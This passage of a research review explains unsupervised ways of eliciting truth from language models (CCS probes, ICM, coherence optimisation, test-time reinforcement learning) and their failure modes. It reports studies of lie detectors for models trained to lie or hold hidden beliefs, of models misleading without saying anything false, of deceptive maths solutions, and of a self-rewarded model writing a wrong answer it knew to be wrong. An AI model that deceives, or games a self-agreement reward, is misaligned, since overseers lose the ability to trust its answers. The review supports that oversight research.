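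The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations can use only features they represent in a suitable form, and the number of letters in a question may not be one of them. Which feature training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training algorithm. It could be truth, but the losses give no reason to expect that.

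### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and positive and negative film reviews. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points. They also tried two standard methods that don't use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, and *k*-means, which sorts data into clusters. All three methods classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts.

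The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, about 50%. PCA and *k*-means now mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and many of the CCS probes predicted it perfectly. Such a probe might accept "positive" for every review followed by "Shed" and "negative" for every review followed by "Banana", which satisfies both losses regardless of what the reviews say.

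In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. All three methods failed to find the review's sentiment and predicted Alice's opinion instead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word she used, rather than represent her opinion. The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, so the probes may have picked up which word was likely to come next.

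In a third version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. According to the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong topic for company texts, as Alice would, but stayed accurate on other texts. PCA and *k*-means were still mostly correct.

These prompts were designed to make the methods fail, so they don't show how often CCS would fail on ordinary data. The effect was also weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times. But another test, on questions about common misconceptions, used no distractors. Adding an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid myths made the methods more accurate on Chinchilla, but a developer without an answer key couldn't tell which wording to trust.

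A probe trained on correct answers worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The activations still contained the right answer, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored it over a more prominent feature.

### What is true and what people believe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The losses were low, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they report in detail, but accuracy was only 50–57%. Many of the probes had learned to detect negation. At one layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for sentences without a "not" and 0.012 for sentences with one, although about half of each group were true.

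Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. It works better for the weighted sum that Burns and colleagues used than for the small neural network that produced these figures, which can detect subtler traces of the negation. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results across the methods they tried.

They also argue that better normalisation wouldn't solve the underlying problem. For any statement *x* and any property *C*, such as being commonly believed, the laws of probability give

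$$P(x \text{ and } C) + P(\text{not } x, \text{ or not } C) = 1.$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most people" can therefore be just as consistent as a probe for "true". For example, most people might accept that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and reject the claim that it isn't. A probe that outputs 1 for the first claim and 0 for the second has zero loss, even though the first claim is false. This probe is a human simulator, which researchers working on latent knowledge want to avoid.

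An accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes. The information a probe extracts counts as the model's belief only if the model also uses it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps coherence as one requirement for a belief-like representation, but treats it as a matter of degree.

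### Whether truth stands out anyway

CCS could still work if truth were usually the most prominent feature left after normalisation. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that it often is. A version of their method that used PCA instead of the two losses was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS, and CCS sometimes worked after training on a single pair of texts. But these results also suggest that the consistency loss contributed little and that most of the success came from comparing paired texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method as implicitly assuming that knowledge is the second most salient feature, after the difference in wording. Labelling data by coherence also depends on truth being salient.

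*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes adding consistency checks by training several probes at once on several related claims. This should rule out features like "Banana", which don't follow the logical relations between claims, but it might not rule out features that represent a person's beliefs, which mostly do. Burns argued in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and identify which one represented the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Their argument seems stronger for more capable models, which should be better at representing other people's views. Neither side has counted the features.

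Later research supports the idea that activations contain information about truth, but not that one probe can find it everywhere. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites work by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions that separate true from false statements across several model families and subjects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that how well a probe generalises depends on the layer it is trained on. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, probes from layers 4 to 10 labelled nearly all true statements false and false statements true, and only those from the middle layers generalised well. A consistency loss would help here because it penalises a probe that classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

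Some statements may also be neither clearly true nor clearly false, but the confidence loss pushes every answer toward one or the other. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two categories.

Simpler methods of detecting lies have been hard to beat. In 2025, Anthropic found that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even for lies that the researchers had trained it to tell. The best technique they tried raised this to 0.88 by asking a model fine-tuned for honesty, not by probing activations.

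Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran a test closer to the original problem. He compared four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open models that were prompted to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. He then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he verified by reading the models' reasoning. Both activation probes became much less accurate, as did a detector based on token probabilities. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

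A reliable truth probe would still miss some deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. If the vault's AI system were asked about the diamond and replied that the camera shows it in place, a truth probe would correctly classify that statement as true.

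## Internal coherence maximization: labelling data by mutual fit

Contrast-consistent search compares only the two answers to a single question, and any yes-or-no feature can pass that test. A stricter test checks how well the labels on hundreds of different questions fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses this test in a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). A language model labels a dataset so that the labels fit together, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

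ICM uses pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each item is a claim to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". Wen and colleagues assume that the model already has concepts like correctness and helpfulness, and that good labels will get it to apply them. They call this approach unsupervised elicitation.

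Two months earlier, *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) proposed a closely related method that answers many inputs jointly. According to EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts the project, the method often does as well as supervised ones.

### The score

For a dataset *D* of claims *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big) \;-\; \sum_i \sum_j c(i,j).$$

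The first sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute each term, a program puts all the other claims and their labels into the prompt and reads the probability the model gives to the remaining label. The second sum counts contradictions, with *c*(*i*, *j*) equal to 1 if the labels on claims *i* and *j* contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the balance between the two sums.

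The rules for contradictions are simple. Two solutions to a maths problem can't both be correct if they give different answers, and response A can't be better than response B if B is better than A.

### Four claims

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
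4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check code, and hacking them means passing them without doing the task. The four claims can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. If opposite comparisons must get opposite labels, four of these labellings contain no contradiction. One is right throughout, one is wrong throughout, and the other two are right about one pair and wrong about the other. If the rule is only that opposite comparisons can't both be true, nine labellings pass, including the one that marks every claim false. Under either rule, the contradiction count gives every passing labelling the same score.

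To see what mutual predictability adds, suppose the model has some idea of how the labels might have come about. It gives a 40% chance that the labeller uses "harmless" in the ordinary sense, 10% that the labeller has it backwards, 5% each to "always true" and "always false", and 40% to random labels. Each labelling then has the following probabilities:

| Labels on claims 1–4 | Probability of the whole labelling | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability |
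|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true (ordinary sense) | 42.5% | 94% | −0.23 |
| True, false, true, false (backwards) | 12.5% | 83% | −0.73 |
| All false, or all true | 7.5% each | 75% | −1.15 |
| False, true, true, false (mixed) | 2.5% | 50% | −2.77 |

For example, changing any one label in the first row gives a labelling with probability 2.5%, so the model predicts each label with probability 42.5/(42.5 + 2.5) ≈ 94%. The mixed labelling scores worst because no single concept explains it. The backwards labelling follows a single concept, and it scores lower than the ordinary labelling only because the model assigns the ordinary sense a higher probability. If we swapped the 40% and the 10%, the backwards labelling would score highest.

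Mutual predictability can also reward trivial labels, especially in large datasets. If a model can predict each of 100 correct labels with 90% probability from the other 99, the total log-probability is 100 × ln 0.9 ≈ −10.5. If all 100 labels are "false", the model may predict each with 99% probability, which raises the total to −1.0. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction rule, the labels almost always collapsed in this way on comparisons of chatbot responses, but rarely on questions about common misconceptions.

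### Searching for the labels

Nobody can try every labelling of 2,000 claims, so ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. It starts with about eight randomly labelled claims and repeats four steps:

1. **Choose** a claim, either a new one or one that already has a label.
2. **Label** it with whichever answer the model finds more probable given the other labels.
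3. **Repair** any contradictions by trying the consistent labels for the conflicting claims and keeping the best-scoring combination.
4. **Accept** the change if the score rises. If it falls by Δ, accept the change with probability *e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>, where the temperature *T* goes down over time.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. The repair step is necessary because maximising the score alone left many contradictions. They probably remained because α usually starts at 50. At that value, as the formula is written, a contradiction lowers the score by no more than a drop of 0.04 in the sum of log probabilities would.

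This version needs every labelled claim to fit in one prompt, which is impossible when the claims include long chatbot conversations. A second version uses fine-tuning instead. The model first labels everything on its own, and a program resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident label. The program then divides the data into several folds. For each fold, it trains a copy of the model on the labels in the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold. The process repeats, and labels that the rest of the data doesn't support tend to change.

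### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges solutions to school maths problems, and in TruthfulQA it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca it compares two chatbot responses. The fourth task is to say which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths and 70 billion for most other tests. The table gives the accuracy of models that learned from different labels, and of CCS probes:

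| Task | Benchmark's labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels worked 2.5 points better than training on human labels. But the human training labels came from one person per item, while the test labels were the majority view of four people. The result therefore shows only that ICM's labels were better than one person's judgments for training a model to predict what most people prefer. On the blog posts, five hired annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their judgments would have been poor training labels.

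Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good, so they reran the experiments with a file that contained no labels, and one of them replicated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. They also compared ICM's labels with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and ICM's labels worked better. They suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels also fit that understanding, and training on the labels is unlikely to correct them.

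The ICM paper also includes a task that the method should fail. The task uses the preferences of an imaginary person who loves poems about the sun, so the preferred poem in each pair always mentions it. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun. ICM's labels may still have fitted together well, but by a different standard of quality.

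### Training an assistant

ICM can also produce a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that in the first version of this experiment, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with such a reward model outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

The current version of the paper uses Claude 4 Sonnet and reports more mixed results. Wen and colleagues used the fold-based method to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then trained an assistant against each reward model for 250,000 episodes. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on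 maths and code.

The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with a production system's preferences rather than with ground truth. ICM did less well when the reward models themselves were tested on the RewardBench benchmark. With 5,000 pairs, ICM slightly beat human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM had a clear advantage only when human labels were scarce. Its reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on Sonnet and 15.2% on Haiku.

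### Simpler methods and failed replications

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of ICM matter. It took the gap between a model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with correctly labelled examples in the prompt, and measured how much of that gap each method closed. Examples with *random* labels closed 53–93% of it, depending on the task. The examples apparently help mainly by showing the model what kind of task it faces.

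They then tried bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples unaided and those labels go into the prompt for the next batch, repeatedly. Combined with a rule against contradictions, this closed 83–100% of the gap, and 91–99% in a version with fine-tuning. Bootstrapping never computes mutual predictability, although choosing each label based on earlier ones may raise it indirectly. In the comments on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher supervising follow-up work became more sceptical that mutual predictability mattered much. Another commenter, who was replicating ICM, also found that consistency mattered more, as did words that name the concept, such as "truthfulness".

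Shrivastava and colleagues also found that, in the original experiments on TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions used the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if the benchmark gave them the same label, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule forces these to be all true or all false, so a model that labels London correctly also gets the others right. Removing the labels from the data file wouldn't prevent this leak if the file still showed which answers shared a label. But the leak can't explain the whole result, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

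The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which makes Llama models less accurate. Some of the improvement that Wen and colleagues attributed to ICM may therefore have come from making up for a badly formatted prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues measured an unaided accuracy of about 75% on the blog posts, compared with about 65% in the original paper.

They couldn't reproduce ICM itself. They used the official code and settings that its developers confirmed, but the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would fix this, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

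Compute is another obstacle. Each step of ICM recomputes the probability of every existing label, so the total work grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

### Misleading features

All of these datasets favoured the method. They contained similar numbers of true and false claims, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature stood out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. Because ICM takes so much compute, they tested bootstrapping as a stand-in, along with CCS and other probes.

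In the first test, the maths prompts included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points when a random solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when the tense was changed. The loss seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model.

Another experiment used political statements with one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, bootstrapping and nearly every other method produced labels that matched political leaning better. This is a realistic version of the sun-poem problem, and it is worse because the labels form a sensible pattern based on political leaning instead of accuracy. Bootstrapping did better on news-site comments. When asked to find sexually explicit comments, it was the only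 method whose labels matched explicitness clearly better than toxicity.

In a third test, the methods had to detect malicious computer commands after seeing training data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method that learned from this data achieved an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

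Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. A good method would score the political judgments near the middle. Instead, these judgments accounted for more than 40% of the variation in every method's scores, so their scores were nearly as extreme as those for the maths solutions. Canavan and colleagues warn that a developer without correct labels might not notice any of these failures.

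### Coherence as joint likelihood

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They consider a policy π that gives one answer to every question *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and define its coherence as

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_1), \ldots, \pi(s_{n-1})\big).$$

The model predicts the first answer without seeing any others, the second given the first, and so on. By the rules of probability, the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log probability of all the answers together, and the sum is the same in any order. Language models follow these rules only approximately, since rearranging the examples in a prompt can change their predictions.

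Maximising coherence can lower accuracy even when the model's probabilities are perfect, which Qiu and colleagues illustrate with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, at 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But mustard is the better guess for burgers alone, at 35% against 30%, and so is ketchup for fries. For a randomly chosen person, guessing mayonnaise twice is more likely to get both answers right, but it gets only 0.6 answers right on average, compared with 0.7 for mustard and ketchup.

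Maximising coherence can also be read as compression, because it means choosing the answers with the shortest description under the model's probabilities. An efficient code needs about log₂(1/*p*) bits for a message of probability *p*, so −χ is the number of bits needed to describe the answers. In the four-claim example, the ordinary labelling takes 1.2 bits and the mixed one takes 5.3.

### The theorem on accuracy

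Statisticians often penalise complicated hypotheses because these can fit a small sample by luck. Qiu and colleagues show that coherence can serve as such a penalty. Suppose we have correct answers for *N* randomly chosen questions, and let *L*(π) = −χ(π) be the description length of a policy. We choose the policy that maximises

$$\text{accuracy on the } N \text{ examples} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2L(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

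With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a policy that takes 300 bits to describe must be about 7 percentage points more accurate on the examples than one that takes 100 bits. If the true answers take *L*\* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen policy's accuracy over all the questions is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4L^* + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The guarantee is stronger when the model gives the true answers higher probability, but it is loose. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions, we have 10,000 labelled examples, and the model gives each true answer a probability of 90%. The true answers then take about 1,520 bits to encode, and the guaranteed accuracy is only 22%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

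Their main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that depends on which model supplies the description lengths. The bound is highest for the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source of the true answers. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one source using a code designed for another. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to the source of the true answers and therefore gives the highest bound.

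The theorem holds only when δ is so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. In the example above, a description length ten times larger would push the bound below zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Qiu and colleagues caution that the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that coherence works better than other penalties in practice, a comparison they haven't run.

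The theorem also doesn't directly apply to ICM, because it assumes *N* correct answers and ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data serves as the labelled examples, and that maximising coherence alone then has the same effect if the number of unlabelled questions is right. They call this a conjecture and give only a heuristic argument for it.

### When the model's expectations are wrong

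The argument depends most on the assumption that the pretrained model approximates the source of the true answers. But pretraining fits a model to text that people write, including their mistakes. If a misconception is common and internally consistent, the model may assign the false answers a higher joint probability than the true ones.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method would find coherent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, and reply that a pretrained model gives most of these a low probability. They say the truth must have a shorter description than the average policy drawn from the model, but needn't be the model's most probable answer to every question.

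That condition isn't enough. Suppose the four claims concerned a misconception, so that the labelling with a probability of 42.5% was wrong on every claim and the opposite labelling, with a probability of 12.5%, was right. The true labelling would take 3.00 bits to describe, less than the average of 3.06 bits for labellings drawn from the model, so the condition would hold. But the most coherent labelling would still be wrong on every claim. Coherence optimisation looks for the most probable policy, so the true labelling has to be more probable than every false one, and a shorter description than average doesn't guarantee that.

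Qiu and colleagues connect their theory to reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced in 1971. In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Philosophers have debated whether beliefs may support each other, which some consider circular. Mutual predictability allows labels to support each other, while Qiu and colleagues' coherence assesses each answer only against those before it.

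They suggest that false ideologies eventually conflict with new observations, and give the example of slavery, whose defenders had to confront the idea of universal human rights. But in that example, the new idea had to reach people before it could conflict with their beliefs. ICM gets no new information while it labels a dataset.

### Debate, bootstrapping and Gibbs sampling

Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling to find coherent policies. The program picks a question at random, draws a new answer to it given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. Over time, it visits each policy with a frequency proportional to 2<sup>βχ(π)</sup>, where β controls how strongly it favours coherence. In the four-claim example, it would spend 42.5% of its time on the ordinary labelling if β is 1 and about 96% if β is 3.

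They use this to relate three existing methods:

- **Debate**, in which copies of a model argue for and against a proposition, is Gibbs sampling with two questions: why the proposition is right and why it is wrong. Each side revises its argument in reply to the other.
- **Bootstrapping** draws each answer given the earlier ones but never goes back to revise them. It approximates Gibbs sampling when β is close to 1.
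- **ICM** predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. This takes more computation, which limits ICM to tasks with a few possible answers.

The result for debate holds if the two sides take turns. In Qiu and colleagues' version, both sides update at once, each replying to the other's previous argument, and this can fail. In the sauce example, if the answers start as mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup on fries, updating both at once gives mustard or something else on burgers and mayonnaise on fries. The next update reverses the mismatch, and the two answers never agree. Even when the sides take turns, the result concerns only how well the arguments fit each other, not which side is right.

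### Experiments on the theory

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. In the largest, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 100 school maths problems, then revised its answers over 40 rounds of approximate Gibbs sampling. With the best setting, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 separate problems, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

The average peak within a run was higher, at 45.9%, but a developer would need the correct answers to know when to stop. The method was also unstable when each round relied only on the answers from the round before. To prevent collapse, Qiu and colleagues drew half the new answers using the original prompt.

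In another test, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one by one. Scoring related solutions together raised the probabilities of the honest ones more than those of the deceptive ones, and this increase separated the two groups better. Qiu and colleagues conclude that deceiving such a check across many contexts would be equivalent to telling the truth. This conclusion is too strong, because the parts of a false theory could also make each other more predictable if the theory were applied consistently. The researchers acknowledge that their deceptive solutions were artificial.

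They also compared pretrained and further-trained models as sources of the coherence score. As model size increased, scores from pretrained models came to match the quality of eight chatbots more closely than scores from models trained on human preferences did. They measured quality by a public ranking based on users' votes, which is a questionable test of truthfulness.

The clearest example of too much coherence is a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Qiu and colleagues describe as lightly cherry-picked. The model answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, but less useful to someone who wanted to learn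 about photosynthesis.

### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the supervision came from the pretraining data. Several results support this. ICM failed on the sun poems, where nothing the model learned in pretraining favored the right answers. On TruthfulQA, it did somewhat worse than correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one, which had presumably learned more in pretraining. And random labels couldn't have worked so well in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments unless the model could already do much of the task.

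Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the benchmark answers. Wen and colleagues couldn't check Llama's training data, but they point out that the model's unaided accuracy was close to chance on the maths and chatbot tasks, though the stray space makes this weaker evidence. They have better evidence from the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, because its data wasn't in that model's pretraining.

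If the supervision does come from pretraining, these methods are "unsupervised" only in that nobody labels the particular dataset. People wrote the text the model learned from, the task description, and the rules for contradictions. Wen and colleagues also say that people would still need to check whether the model interprets a written principle as intended.

The methods should then stop improving once they have extracted the information already in the model, and Shrivastava and colleagues found some evidence of this. Increasing the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples made fine-tuning on correct labels about 10 percentage points more accurate. Their unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. They didn't test ICM at that size, but it has no obvious source of new information either.

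## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

ICM labels a dataset and then trains a model on the finished labels. Other methods reward the model for agreeing with itself, so it learns to give the answers it already gives most often or most confidently. The model produces new labels at every step, so each update also changes the model that produces the next labels. These methods have considerably raised scores on maths tests, but one of them also produced a model that worked out the right answer to a science question and then wrote 0 instead.

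### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (2025), by Yuxin Zuo and colleagues, introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions in a test without using the correct answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. **Sample.** The model answers each question many times.
2. **Vote.** The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. **Reward.** Each response gets 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
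4. **Update.** The training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more probable, and the next step samples from the updated model.

The update typically uses GRPO, which compares the responses to one question with each other. *SelectTTRL* (2026), a later variant, sets out the calculation. If *rᵢ* is the reward for response *i*, and *r̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, the response's advantage is

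$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose five of eight responses give the answer 12 and three give 15. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the five responses get an advantage of 0.77 and the three get −1.29. These numbers are the same whether or not 12 is correct. If all eight responses give the same answer, every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. So once a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, training on that question with TTRL can't correct it.

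The reported gains are large. According to Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-response majority vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. *TTRL* claims that the method performs almost as well as training on the test questions with their correct answers. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, found a much bigger gap when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of maths problems:

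| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| TTRL | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| Correct answers | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |

This comparison puts TTRL at a disadvantage, because a model that trains repeatedly on the correct answers to a test can memorise them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, avoided this by training on a separate set of problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct then scored 67.8% on MATH-500 with TTRL and 67.4% with GRPO and correct answers. But the untrained model already scored 65.4% with a few examples in its prompt, so neither kind of training raised the score much.

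### Rewards for confidence

Some methods reward confidence instead of agreement. Intuitor, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a score called self-certainty. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give the formula for a response *o* to a question *q*:

$$r(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big).$$

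Here |*o*| is the number of tokens in the response, *U* gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is high if the model's predictions are far from uniform at each step. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.43 nats, and one of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores 2.08. The score has no maximum because it keeps growing as the probabilities of the less likely tokens approach zero.

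Agarwal et al. and Prabhudesai et al. reward low entropy, which also favours concentrated predictions. The same two predictions have entropies of 0.94 and 0.17 nats. Another method, EMPO, groups answers by meaning and bases its reward on those groups.

A majority reward requires other responses to agree with the answer. A response can get a high self-certainty score without that agreement, even if the model gives a different answer with equal confidence on the next try.

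### What agreement can add

A simple example shows why rewarding agreement can improve accuracy, and where the improvement should end. On 70 of 100 problems, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. Suppose that training moves each problem to its own majority answer:

| | 70 problems | 30 problems | All 100 |
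|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy after training | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Agreement with the majority, before and after | 0.6 → 1 | 0.6 → 1 | 0.6 → 1 |

Mean accuracy rises from 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 to 0.70 and stops there. A majority vote over many responses from the model before this training would also have been right on 70 problems. Training saves the user from sampling many times, but it adds no correct answers beyond those from the vote.

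It also removes some. Before training, someone who could check answers, for example by running a program, would have found the right one among eight responses to one of the 30 problems about 98% of the time. After training, they would never find it. The reward rises in exactly the same way on both groups of problems, so a developer can't use it to detect the loss.

Zhang and colleagues state the general result as a proposition about model collapse. Let *y*\* be the model's most probable answer to a question *x*. If gradient ascent maximises the majority reward, the probability π(*y*\* | *x*) converges to 1. If *y*\* is wrong, the model earns more and more reward for giving it.

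The reason is easy to see with two answers. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) its log odds. The expected reward is *p*, and its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

The slope is 0.24 when *p* is 0.6. It shrinks as *p* approaches 1 but never becomes negative, so every step moves the model further towards the majority answer.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Zhang and colleagues leave this penalty out of the objective they analyse. With a penalty of weight λ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy in the two-answer model gives the majority answer a probability of *p*₀*e*<sup>1/λ</sup> / (*p*₀*e*<sup>1/λ</sup> + 1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is its starting probability. An answer that starts at 60% would settle at 80% if λ is 1, but above 99.99% if λ is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001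 in their own experiments, and Rahman and colleagues used 0.001, so the penalty would hardly have changed where training ended.

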